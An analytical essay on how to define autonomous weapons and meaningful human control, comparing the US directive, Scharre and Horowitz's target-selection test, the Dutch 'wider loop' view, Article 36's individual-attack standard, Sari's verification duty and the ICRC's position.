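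None of these definitions forbids anything. Horowitz pointed out in 2025 that the directive does not require a human in the loop, which surprises people who think it is a ban. According to Scharre, the original policy expressly allowed weapons to select targets unsupervised if they used only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. His example is the MALD-J, a small air-launched decoy that flies through enemy territory and jams radars. The policy also allowed supervised autonomy, within narrow limits, for defending crewed vehicles and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Other autonomous weapons go to the senior review panel, which can clear them without requiring a person to approve each target.

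In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, a Pentagon official says that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may accurately describe the department's current use of AI software, but it is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, unless the official did not count those as AI.

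The department revised the directive in January 2023. Garamone (2023), in the department's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, described its core as unchanged. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Gallego (2026), a US senator, dates the memorandum to 5 June in a letter about the directive, which makes the deadline 3 September 2026. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early October, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. However, the Pentagon may have revised it without an announcement, as NDTV reported it did with its targeting doctrine in April. The memorandum does not mention the directive's definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating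 them without starting again.

### Five weapons compared

One can make the criterion more exact by comparing the targets the operator chose with everything the weapon could reach and would accept as a target. If the weapon could hit only what the operator chose, the operator selected the target. Otherwise, the weapon makes part of the choice. The five weapons below leave progressively more of that choice to the machine.

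The simplest case is a missile sent to coordinates. Some cruise missiles navigate by comparing the ground beneath them with a stored map. The planners know the place and believe that, say, a particular bunker stands there. The missile makes small corrections to its course but does not choose the target, since it will hit whatever is at those coordinates. The flight can take several hours, so the planners' knowledge of what is there can be badly out of date by the time the missile arrives, even though the missile did not choose the target.

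An anti-radiation missile homes in on the signals that a radar emits. The American version, HARM, has a range of about 90 kilometres and a top speed of more than 1,200 kilometres per hour, so Scharre and Horowitz estimate its flight time at roughly four and a half minutes. The crew fire at a particular radar they have detected, and the missile controls the final steering. If a similar radar is transmitting nearby, the missile may hit that one instead, and the crew have to prevent this by choosing when and from where to fire.

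The sensor fuzed weapon is an American bomb for use against groups of vehicles. A pilot sees enemy tanks, judges that they are proper targets and releases the weapon over them. It scatters submunitions called skeets, each of which fires an explosive charge if its infrared sensor detects a hot object below. The pilot knows which group is under attack but not which skeet will hit which tank. Scharre counts this as a human choice of target because the pilot could judge the group as a whole. But that judgement covers only the vehicles the pilot saw. A skeet could presumably also fire at a civilian lorry with a warm engine, hidden under trees beside the tanks.

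Harpy has a range of about 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours in the air. Its operators believe there are enemy radars somewhere in an area and know what kinds of signal the weapon will accept. They don't know which radar it will attack, or where or when, because the weapon determines all three. The long flight matters because radars can move. A truck-mounted radar travelling at 40 kilometres per hour could cover about 3 kilometres during a HARM's flight and 108 kilometres during Harpy's. Even operators who knew the position of every radar at launch might not know what was next to a given radar two hours later.

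The last weapon is the encapsulated torpedo mine, which lies in the sea until a passing ship sets it off. It then releases a torpedo from a capsule to track a nearby vessel, whereas an ordinary mine explodes where it lies. Russia and China had such a mine, the PMK-2, in service in 2015. The people who lay the mine know its position and presumably its settings, but not which ship will set it off or when. The mine and its torpedo determine both, so Scharre and Horowitz place it with Harpy.

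They leave ordinary mines out, although they concede that nobody has chosen the particular ship that such a mine sinks. A strict test of selection would therefore class every mine as autonomous. Their reasons are that mines are simple and predictable, that people know where they have laid them or which area they have mined, and that a mine can't pursue a target. These are sensible reasons to treat mines separately, but they depend on the machine's complexity and freedom of movement, so the choice of the specific target does not decide every case by itself.

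### Similar seekers with opposite labels

Scharre grants that Harpy's seeker may work the same way as the one in a homing anti-radar missile. Two weapons with nearly the same sensor can therefore have opposite labels, which will look arbitrary to anyone who expects "autonomous" to describe a machine's abilities. He replies that the label depends on what the operator decides, and that a longer flight and a wider field of view change this decision even when the seeker stays the same.

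Scharre and Horowitz add a practical test. A missile that can't search is useless unless its crew already know of a target, because it will run out of fuel before it finds one. Someone therefore has to choose a target before launch. The test works well for HARM and Harpy, whose flight times differ by a factor of about 36. But "useless" is a little strong. A crew that expected some radar in a valley to switch on within four minutes might think a missile worth firing, even though nobody had picked out a particular radar.

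Weapons in between are harder to classify. Suppose an anti-radar missile can stay in the air for half an hour, and its crew fires it at a radar they have detected. The enemy switches that radar off. The missile circles, and after twenty minutes it attacks a different radar that has begun to transmit. So the missile, not its crew, selected the radar it hit. Scharre and Horowitz's definitions can classify this missile only if we know whether its makers intended it to switch targets. An inspector could partly determine that by measuring the missile's endurance and field of view, and by testing whether its software looks for another target after losing the first.

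The directive also allows for some error in ordinary homing missiles. It classes missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the seeker's view, but it sets no minimum probability. If the best available tactics gave a 95 per cent chance, the seeker would have an unselected object in view in about five of every hundred launches. In crowded waters the best available chance might be much lower, and the missile would apparently still be semi-autonomous. A minimum would help, though crews might not be able to estimate the probability reliably in combat.

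### How large a "specific target group" can be

The semi-autonomous class includes weapons aimed at "specific target groups", but neither the directive's 2012 definitions nor Scharre and Horowitz's set a limit on the size of a group. Three tanks on a road are clearly a group, and a column of two hundred vehicles might be one too. If "all the air defence radars in this province" also qualified, Harpy would become semi-autonomous without any change to the weapon or its use.

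The best answer relies on the word "specific" and sets no number. Scharre says that the person who launches Harpy does not direct it against any particular radars "or even groups of radars", whereas a pilot using the sensor fuzed weapon is aware of the vehicles under attack. On this reading, a group is specific if the operator has picked out its members by observing them. A description such as "tanks in the valley" would not be enough, because it also applies to tanks that nobody has seen. A government therefore could not count a category of targets as a specific group just by naming it.

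This view leaves open how well the operator must know the members of a target group. A pilot may see a column through haze and estimate that it has about forty vehicles, and more may join while the weapon is falling. A fixed upper limit on group size would be easier to enforce but would not solve this problem, since an operator can be wrong about three vehicles and right about thirty.

Armed forces could make the test usable by recording an image of the group, a count, its boundary on the map and the time before they release the weapon. Suppose the record shows ten vehicles within the boundary and the weapon hits twelve. A lawyer would then know that at least two were outside the recorded group, and could ask whether the pilot had seen them. A record that gave only a type of vehicle and a large area would suggest that nobody had chosen a specific group. These records would show whether the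 pilot had a particular group to judge, though not whether the pilot's judgement was sound.

### Design and intended use

Intention is the hardest part of the criterion to check. Scharre observes that a sensor fuzed weapon would be selecting its own targets if the pilot released it without knowing of any vehicles in the area. The bomb's class would then depend on what the pilot knew. He and Horowitz conclude that one has to look at both the hardware and how armed forces mean to use it, including their doctrine and procedures.

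The directive makes this more difficult because it defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do and a semi-autonomous one by what it *is intended* to do. The sensor fuzed weapon seems to meet both definitions, since it could attack vehicles that nobody had seen but is not intended to. The directive removes the overlap for missiles that lock on after launch by listing them as semi-autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz remove it more generally by adding "is intended to" to the definition of an autonomous weapon too. That makes the two classes consistent, but a government could then change a weapon's label by changing its stated plans.

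They can reply that hardware limits what a government can plausibly claim. Nobody needs 2.7 hours of endurance to attack a radar that is 50 kilometres away and already transmitting. A short flight is good evidence that a missile's users have to know of a target beforehand. Design is therefore evidence of intention, though it can mislead. In the 1980s the United States had an anti-ship Tomahawk that could search for ships and a better-known land-attack Tomahawk that worked quite differently. An inspector could not tell from the missile's name or general type who chose the target.

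The table lists what an inspector could examine on each of the five weapons and what a lawyer with access to military records could examine after an attack. The entries are inferences from how the weapons work.

| Weapon | On the weapon | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Missile sent to coordinates | Whether it also has a seeker that could divert it | The coordinates, and the evidence about what stood there |
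| Anti-radiation missile | Endurance, field of view, ability to circle | The radar that the crew detected, and the one that the missile hit |
| Sensor fuzed weapon | The area that the skeets cover and how long they stay in the air | Images of the group, with a count and a boundary |
| Harpy | Endurance, search patterns, the radar signals it accepts | The area, period and signal types that operators set, but no particular radar |
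| Encapsulated torpedo mine | The signals that open the capsule, and the torpedo's range | The mine's position, settings and date of laying, but no particular ship |

A military lawyer could use both columns, but outsiders usually have neither. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had undergone or would undergo the directive's review. The public therefore can't see how the department applies its definitions to difficult cases. A treaty might give foreign inspectors access to hardware, but they would be unlikely to see wartime targeting records.

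Negotiators who wanted a selection rule that inspectors could apply would need a substitute based on hardware. They might count a weapon as autonomous if its seeker accepts a whole class of targets and it can search or wait for more than, say, ten minutes. This test would cover Harpy and the torpedo mine. It would exclude HARM and the sensor fuzed weapon, which are in the air too briefly, and the missile sent to coordinates, which has no such seeker. It would therefore sort all five as Scharre and Horowitz do. But it would also cover ordinary sea mines, unless negotiators exempted them, and a long-range anti-ship missile that could search for ships, even if its crew only fired it at a ship they had already identified.

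## The view that human control lies in the whole targeting process

Some writers, most of them Dutch, think that human control depends mainly on the people who decide to use a weapon. Before the weapon leaves its aircraft, these people have set the aims of the campaign, studied and approved targets, chosen the weapon, and decided where and when to use it. An inspector learns little about them by measuring a missile's endurance. A label that describes only what happens after launch therefore misses most of the human decisions in an attack.

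### The narrow loop and the wider loop

An early statement of this view is AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by two councils that advise the Dutch government on international affairs and international law. The councils call a weapon's own selection and engagement of targets the "narrow loop", and the whole targeting process around it the "wider loop". People are outside Harpy's narrow loop but still in the wider loop, because they set its target type, search area and search time before a commander decides to launch it.

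The councils also argue that the crucial decision comes earlier with an autonomous weapon than with a rifle. It comes when a commander decides to deploy and activate the weapon, rather than just before the shot. The commander must therefore know how likely the weapon is to misread its sensor data and whether its settings could allow it to attack false targets.

The councils keep the usual definition of an autonomous weapon but apply it more widely than Scharre does, and say that the sensor fuzed weapon shares most of Harpy's characteristics. They deny that calling a weapon autonomous settles whether people control it. The Dutch government repeated this reasoning in a paper to parliament and placed people in the wider loop because they program the target criteria and decide on deployment.

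Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues against calling any weapon "autonomous". He objects to the demand that a machine must itself tell soldiers from civilians and weigh the harm of an attack. He argues that the law of war requires attacks to have lawful effects, which people can achieve by choosing where to use a weapon. On this reasoning, a weapon that can't tell a tank from a bus could still be lawful if people used it only where there are no buses.

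Much of the detail comes from *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018). Ekelhof attended military courses and exercises and spoke to more than fifty practitioners. These sources are connected. Two Dutch ministries commissioned her research, she observed the councils' meetings, and Roorda thanks her and a member of the councils' joint committee for comments on his chapter.

### NATO's six phases

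NATO plans deliberate attacks in a cycle of six phases. Ekelhof places the six steps of the kill chain within the fifth phase.

Politicians act before the cycle begins. The North Atlantic Council, where all member states are represented, decides that the alliance will intervene and sets the overall goals. It also approves broad sets of targets, such as ground forces, military leadership or electric power. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, has to ask the council before adding a target it has not approved. The table summarises what happens next, based on Roorda's and Ekelhof's accounts.

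| Phase | Who decides or advises | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The joint force commander | What the campaign must achieve, and within what limits |
| 2. Target development | Intelligence staff and advisers, then the commander | Which particular targets to approve, and in what order |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff who match weapons to targets | Which weapons would work, how many, and with what expected harm to civilians |
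| 4. Assignment | The commander | Which force attacks which target, with what weapon and under what restrictions |
| 5. Planning and execution | The assigned unit's commander, then the crew | Details such as the time and direction of attack, then the release of the weapon |
| 6. Assessment | Staff | Whether the attack worked and was lawful, and what to change |

The third phase is when staff would first consider using a weapon that finds its own targets. Roorda says they would compare it with the other available weapons and reject it for any target they could not lawfully use it against. In practice, the phases overlap, and when weapons are scarce, staff sometimes choose targets to suit the weapons they have.

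### One target's path through the lists

Most of the work on a particular target takes place in the second phase. Suppose analysts studying an enemy's air defences notice a walled compound that seems to pass orders to several missile batteries. The compound matters because of its connections, so the analysts must understand the whole network to recognise its importance. Ekelhof reports that such a study can take many months and should preferably begin in peacetime.

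Staff then vet the compound, checking that the intelligence is correct and that orders do pass through it. Next they validate it, which includes an early version of the legal and civilian-harm checks in the kill chain's target step. They also ask whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives, whether it would interfere with other operations, whether the site is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if they left it alone.

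If the compound passes, one of the components (the land, sea, air and special operations forces) nominates it for the joint target list. This list contains all the known targets the alliance is considering, so being on it does not yet mean a target is approved. Two other lists limit what forces may do. If there were a clinic next door, staff might put the compound on the restricted target list and allow an attack only at night and with a small bomb. If the compound itself turned out to be a working hospital, it would belong on the no-strike list. Ekelhof describes both lists as subsets of the joint target list, which seems odd for the no-strike list, since nobody should be considering its entries for attack.

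A working group reviews the compound, several times if necessary, and presents it to a board. The board usually includes legal and political advisers, representatives of the components and the member states, and the commander. The commander can approve the target, reject it or suspend it for lack of intelligence. An approved target goes on the joint prioritised target list with a proposed means of attack and the component responsible.

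Before the attack, the crew normally make one last check in the fix step, when they use their own sensors to positively identify the target. If they can't see it, they have to rely on the work others have done.

### A pilot who cannot see the target

In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot with orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The bombs steer themselves to coordinates using satellite navigation. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates and aim points, an estimate of the harm to civilians, recommended weapons and a weather forecast.

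The pilot then finds the target by flying to within range of the coordinates. The pilot can't confirm the target by sight, so the fix step depends on the headquarters' validation and the aircraft's systems. The compound doesn't move, so there is little to track. In the target step, the pilot only has to load the coordinates, and may be allowed to strike without further approval because the risk to civilians is low. A computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. During the flight, the pilot doesn't gather intelligence about the compound or analyse the legality of the attack.

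A step table would accurately put this pilot in the loop at the target step, but it would give a poor idea of who judged the target. Article 36, a British campaign group, doesn't accept "simply pressing a 'fire' button in response to indications from a computer" as human control. Ekelhof thinks asking whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question. Control in such an attack is "distributed" among many people, so she would ask whether the armed force as a whole controls the important decisions.

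She also cites research by the Center for Naval Analyses on American drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan, where crews controlled the aircraft remotely. It found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the entire process, including planning and training, not just on the aircraft. This is good evidence that having a person at the controls isn't enough, but it doesn't show that good planning could replace that person.

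The F-16 example has a similar limit. People at a headquarters chose the particular compound to be bombed, so Scharre and Horowitz could accept every detail of the example and still call the bomb semi-autonomous. Harpy's planners also set objectives and conditions, but none of them approved the particular radar that it destroys. To cover Harpy, defenders of the wider loop must also claim that approving a type of target within an area gives people enough control.

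### The objection that planning control is too permissive

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject that claim and call the Dutch approach "overly permissive". They concede that it has some use when planners know that a target exists and where it is, but call it "largely unhelpful" in dynamic targeting, because planners can't examine a target that has not yet appeared.

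They worry most about weapons that circle for a long time where civilians are present, because the conditions that justified the launch may change while the weapon is in the air. A state owes those civilians a duty of care, which it can fulfil only through people who can influence what happens. If nobody can influence the weapon after launch, the state still has this duty but can no longer fulfil it.

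Limits on area and time are not enough for them either, unless the limits are so tight that every targeting decision can be traced to a person. They accept a salvo of missiles fired at one line of tanks that an operator has identified, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but not a missile that searches a defined area for anything that looks like a tank.

Others have made similar complaints. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote a 2019 ICRC statement that ideas such as the wider loop "do not adequately capture the requirement for human control" under the law of war. Ekelhof's post on the ICRC's blog gives her own opinion. In the Dutch parliament, the party GroenLinks said the government was wrong to settle for control in the wider loop and should insist on at least a human on the loop.

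### How planners can restrict a weapon

Roorda's chapter contains a reply, although it appeared before Amoroso and Tamburrini's report. He says that every attack has a point of no return, after which people can no longer influence its direct effects. This point comes late in the flight of a cruise missile that its operators can redirect, but at launch for a machine that searches an area for tanks. The person who lets the attack pass this point must consider the present situation, how it could change before the weapon strikes, how the weapon will behave, and how reliable the intelligence is. That person should postpone or cancel the attack unless convinced that its effects will be lawful.

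Planners can also reduce the uncertainty by shrinking the area, shortening the time between the decision and the effect, or limiting the weapon to targets that do not look like anything civilian nearby. They can collect more intelligence, warn civilians, set up a perimeter, reprogram the weapon or choose another one.

A hypothetical example shows how much these limits can achieve. Suppose that in one district, one civilian vehicle that the weapon would mistake for a tank appears per 100 square kilometres per hour. A weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for six minutes would meet, on average, one such vehicle in every hundred missions. The same weapon searching 400 square kilometres for two and a half hours would meet an average of ten per mission. But planners can rely on this calculation only if they know the rate and it stays the same. If a blocked road diverts traffic through the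 district an hour after launch, the estimate is wrong, and nobody can act on the new information.

Some evidence suggests that armed forces do refuse such risks. The British Brimstone missile can search for targets inside a box that its operator designates. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that an early version worked only in this mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a change that would let a person pick out the target with a laser. Roorda could cite this as an example of planning control, because people examined the weapon and the conditions and declined to use it as it was. Amoroso and Tamburrini can point out that the remedy was to restore a human choice of target.

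This caution may not last in a larger war. Ekelhof reports that NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. Staff then have to react to events and have less time for the checks that the wider loop depends on. She also warns that states in a major conflict might drop their own restrictions because their enemies take more risks.

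### A fixed site and a target that appears suddenly

Planning control works best against a fixed site. If an entire enemy headquarters complex is a lawful target, it may matter little which building an autonomous weapon picks, provided it can't leave the complex. Planners have examined the site and can compare the expected harm with that of an artillery attack on it.

Even there, circumstances can change between approval and attack. Ekelhof gives the example of a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre. A week later the command centre may have moved and local people may have returned to the building. The coordinates would still be right, but the approval would be out of date. Neither a pilot above the clouds nor a machine would notice the change, so the remedy is fresh intelligence just before the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini's own scheme for control before the use of force would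 also have a person confirm that nothing has changed.

In dynamic targeting, a human crew may know even less than the F-16 pilot did. Ekelhof writes in an ICRC post that a pilot may take off with only the coordinates of an area and receive the target by radio, with as little information as possible. The pilot may not learn what type of target it is. The wider targeting process is shorter in this case, but it still includes a decision about the particular target. Roorda notes that staff must gather the missing data and nominate the target, and that someone with the authority to engage must then approve the attack.

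A weapon that searches by itself removes that decision. NATO's staff may have approved "enemy vehicles of a certain type" as a set, but they would normally still have to develop each vehicle as a target before anyone attacked it. The weapon skips this step, so an approval given at launch has to replace it. Roorda seems to recognise the difficulty, because one of his options is to limit operations that lead to dynamic targeting. This makes the reply persuasive for small areas and short periods, but it is much weaker for Harpy's long flights, unless planners know that nothing civilian in the area could match the weapon's criteria.

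The wider loop is also of little use for weapons like Phalanx and Patriot. Ekelhof leaves them out of her analysis because forces defending themselves don't go through an elaborate targeting process. That is a large gap, because most of the self-firing systems in the SIPRI survey were defensive.

### Rules for commanders who use autonomous weapons

The reply that planners *can* restrict a weapon would be stronger if they were required to. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) proposes rules for this. He thinks Pentagon policy covers how to get approval to develop an autonomous weapon but gives too little guidance on when a commander may use one. He notes that the word "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in Directive 3000.09 but doesn't make clear what commanders have to do.

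His proposal has four parts:

- **Certification.** The people who plan for and operate these weapons would need special training and a formal qualification.
- **Authority.** Policy would state which commanders can release which weapon. A joint task force or division might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones.
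- **Restrictions.** Staff would complete a checklist of flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and the longest time that a weapon may operate without human contact. Policy could also forbid some uses outright, such as attacks on people or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones.
- **Accountability.** Units would report and investigate every unintended attack, and a shared database could record these incidents, as the military already does for aviation accidents.

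If trained staff have planned a lawful attack in this way, Deveraux would count that as enough human judgement to launch the weapon. His rules would make Roorda's options easier to enforce, because investigators could compare what a weapon did with the limits on the checklist. But he also says that chaotic situations, such as when the enemy is overrunning a position, require less certainty about a target. A commander could then relax the restrictions when mistakes are most likely.

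A further difficulty is that control through planning requires good knowledge of the area, and some autonomous weapons are most useful where commanders lack it. In one of his own scenarios, a headquarters sends autonomous weapons deep into enemy territory, where communications are poor, to hunt for command posts. The weapons might look for tents with heavy radio emissions. A field hospital might match that description, so planners would need to know there was none in the area. Yet Deveraux says the whole point of such weapons is to attack a large area with limited information about the targets.

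American officials have faced this problem before. Deveraux cites Work's account of the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small weapon designed to search for its own targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared unintended attacks, especially over larger areas or longer missions.

### Where planning control runs out

Deveraux holds that a human is always in the loop, because people design every weapon, give it a mission and decide when to use it. He would redefine the loop to include all of this, which he says would rule out "the possibility of a weapon not being under human control". Every weapon, even a land mine, would then count as having a human in the loop, so the label could not distinguish one weapon from another. Roorda's claim that weapons are never truly autonomous has nearly the same result, though he also asks how well the person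 who launched the weapon judged its effects. The answer can distinguish a careful attack from a careless one, but it classifies uses of a weapon rather than the weapon itself.

In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021), the Dutch councils AIV and CAVV still place human control at every stage from design to deployment, but they now urge a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which they define as weapons that select and engage specific targets without human involvement. They would allow semi-autonomous weapons if the people who decide to use them understand the information and the context well enough to make an informed decision.

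It is unclear which side of this line Harpy falls on. People set its target criteria and search area, which counted as human involvement in 2015. But the councils also describe the weapons they would ban as ones that learn their own rules and attack without human involvement "or without the possibility of human intervention". Harpy doesn't learn its own rules, but nobody can intervene after launch.

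## The view that the last human judgement before force decides

Some lawyers and campaigners care most about whether anyone can still intervene after launch. They ask when a person last had the chance to judge this attack on this target, and what that person could know at the time. They want that judgement to be about the particular thing the weapon will hit. Roorda's point of no return is a similar idea, but he would accept a judgement about a type of target in a limited area.

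Their view also differs from Scharre and Horowitz's because it takes account of time. Planners who send a cruise missile to a bunker have chosen a specific target, and that is enough for Scharre and Horowitz even if the flight lasts several hours. On the last-judgement view, those hours count against the missile because nobody has looked at the bunker since. A crew that can redirect a missile in flight can look again shortly before impact. Harpy does badly on both timing and specificity, because its operators' last judgement may be more than two and a half hours old and never concerned a particular radar.

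### Individual attacks and the final interaction

Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the campaign group Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the debate. From 2013 its papers called for a legal requirement of meaningful human control over *individual attacks*, so general approval of a campaign or a type of target would not be enough. Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave a legal reason in 2016, in a passage that Sari quotes. The law of war places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which Moyes takes to mean people. He therefore argues that a person must apply legal judgement to an attack on "that specific military objective at that time", and that programming a machine to do this instead would abrogate human agency.

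This standard depends on what counts as one attack. If a weapon destroys five vehicles in one flight, Article 36 might require one human judgement or five. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats each time a weapon selects and strikes something as a separate attack, so this flight would involve five. Lawyers disagree about this. Jonathan Kwik, whom Sari cites, thinks the narrowest reading, under which every firing is an attack, would essentially preclude autonomous weapons.

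Estonia and Finland said in a joint paper for the United Nations talks in 2018 that the most critical point is "the final interaction between a human [and] a weapon system" before the system delivers force. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree, and they quote a similar remark by Brazil that most legal obligations concern the use of a weapon, particularly the decision to engage.

The final interaction has an advantage over a phrase like "meaningful control" because an investigator could probably find it in a weapon's log. But an interaction need not involve any judgement. Launching Harpy is an interaction, and so is pressing a button without reading the screen. The formula identifies the moment to examine, but an investigator still has to ask what the person knew then and whether they were considering a particular target.

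### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, ranked the possible arrangements by how much control the person has. The table follows Amoroso and Tamburrini's version of his scale, which changes levels 4 and 5 slightly.

| Level | Who proposes a target | Who approves the attack | Who can veto it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | The person, who also starts the attack | The person, by not attacking |
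| 2 | A program, which suggests several | A person, who chooses among them | The person, by choosing none |
| 3 | A program, which selects the target | A person, who must agree before the attack | The person, by refusing |
| 4 | A program | Nobody; the program goes ahead | A supervisor, who can override it or abort |
| 5 | A program, following goals that people set at planning or activation | Nobody; the program goes ahead | Nobody |

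The first three levels of Sharkey's scale all put a human in the loop, level 4 puts one on the loop, and level 5 involves no human. The label "in the loop" therefore doesn't distinguish between the first three levels. At level 2 the person has alternatives to compare, while at level 3 the person can only accept or refuse a single proposal, and may do so carelessly.

The scale shows who decides but not when. A crew at level 1 might choose a target and fire a missile that takes three hours to arrive. A supervisor at level 4 could stop an attack until its last second. The crew has more control over the choice of target, but the supervisor has a later chance to notice that something is wrong. Someone who cares about the last human judgement needs to know both the level and the time between that judgement and the strike.

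### The duty to verify a target

Sari gives a legal argument for paying attention to the individual target, although he does not conclude that a person must always make the final judgement. His argument concerns Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under this article, anyone who plans an attack or decides to carry it out must do everything feasible to check that its targets are lawful military objectives. The same duty exists in customary law, so it also binds states that never joined the treaty.

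Sari divides the duty into four elements:

1. **Gathering information.** The attacker has to find out what the possible target is and what is happening around it.
2. **Judging its reliability.** A report may be old, mistaken or the result of enemy deception.
3. **Legal characterisation.** The attacker applies the law to the facts and decides whether the thing is a military objective that no other rule protects.
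4. **Picking out the individual target**, which he calls individuation. The attacker confirms that the thing about to be hit is the one that the earlier findings concern.

Only the third element appears expressly in the article, and Sari infers the others from the article's wording, its drafting history and military practice. The law also does not specify how certain an attacker must be. British guidance gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial, and Norway's manual requires that the target be more likely lawful than not. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief held in good faith. Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the necessary certainty depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. This is difficult to apply to a machine, because somebody has to program a threshold into it.

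He then argues that the duty concerns a specific thing. The article refers to "the objectives to be attacked", meaning the things that force will actually hit. A person can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object on a sensor's screen is a launcher or a lorry. International judges have reasoned similarly. In 2009, the appeal judges in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, refused to treat attacks as lawful merely because of the zones in which they took place, and required each incident to be examined separately.

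The duty also continues until the attack. Danish and Norwegian military manuals state that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty, because the intelligence has to stay current. Britain's manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere.

Sari then applies this to weapons that find their own targets. When an operator launches such a weapon towards a category of targets, there is not yet an individual target to identify. The operator can do much of what the first three elements require, but not what the fourth requires. The duty therefore remains unfulfilled after launch until someone or something has identified the object the weapon will hit.

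The ICRC rejects a commander's defence that checking the target after launch was impossible and that the law requires only what is feasible. If another available weapon would let a person intervene and reduce the harm to civilians, the commander may have to use that weapon instead. Otherwise, armed forces could escape the duty to check targets by buying weapons that make checking impossible.

### How two weapons divide the work

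Sari compares two arrangements modelled on real Israeli weapons, Harpy and the SPICE-250. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera and software trained to recognise certain kinds of target. Its maker, Rafael, says the pilot normally assigns each bomb a target. Sari supposes instead that people send the bomb to search an area for air defence vehicles and self-propelled guns whose positions they don't know.

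| Element | Harpy | Bomb modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People collect radar signatures beforehand; the weapon senses signals in its area | People build target profiles beforehand; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Judging reliability | People set the required certainty; the weapon compares each signal with its library | People set the required certainty; the weapon compares each object with features it has learned |
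| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon changes its own profiles |
| Picking out the target | The weapon | The weapon, which also ranks the candidates and follows the one it chooses |

Both weapons pick out the individual target, but the bomb's task is harder. Harpy searches for the radar emission that defines its category of target and dives as soon as it confirms a match. If the radar stops transmitting, Harpy aborts the attack. The bomb relies on visible features that military vehicles tend to have but that don't define them, so its reliability depends on how well appearance indicates what a vehicle is. The bomb must also keep following the same vehicle between detection and impact.

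Sari may slightly understate the difficulty of Harpy's task. A signature can reveal the type of radar but not who operates it, and opposing armies sometimes buy the same equipment. The people who compile the signature library have to rule out such overlap in the target area.

His comparison also shows how a weapon could take over part of the third element. If the bomb adjusted its criteria for identifying a self-propelled gun during a mission, it would no longer be applying only the category that people had approved. It might begin to classify a crane on a lorry as a match, though no lawyer would have considered whether cranes were lawful targets.

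### The Red Cross view on timing

Like Article 36, the ICRC holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine, but it differs on when they must decide. An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without intervention once someone has activated it, so people have to make their legal assessments before activation. The ICRC therefore regards every later strike as an attack that began at activation. It compares this with a 1996 treaty protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine instead of when somebody sets it off.

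The person who activates the weapon must then make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. This includes allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. The ICRC admits that people can do this only if strict limits reduce the number of possible outcomes. It wants limits on the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and would allow these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

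The type of target matters as well. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, and their status seldom changes during a mission. A hotel is a military objective only while troops are using it. A person's status can change within seconds, because a soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound becomes protected. In a working paper for the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the others to military objectives by nature.

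Sari objects that, under the ICRC's position, nobody could fulfil the duty of verification for a weapon that selects its own targets, because only people may make the legal assessments and the individual target is unknown at launch. Every such weapon would therefore be unlawful. Some scholars accept that result, but the ICRC does not. Sari concludes that the ICRC should give up the claim that machines may never perform any part of a legal assessment.

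The ICRC has a partial answer. Suppose a navy knows that the only vessels in a stretch of sea are four enemy warships, and that no other vessel can enter before its weapon shuts down. The commander has verified all four, so a person has judged whichever one the weapon hits. This works only if the commander knows every possible target individually, so it does not work for a valley where an unknown number of vehicles come and go. That is presumably why the ICRC's limits are so strict.

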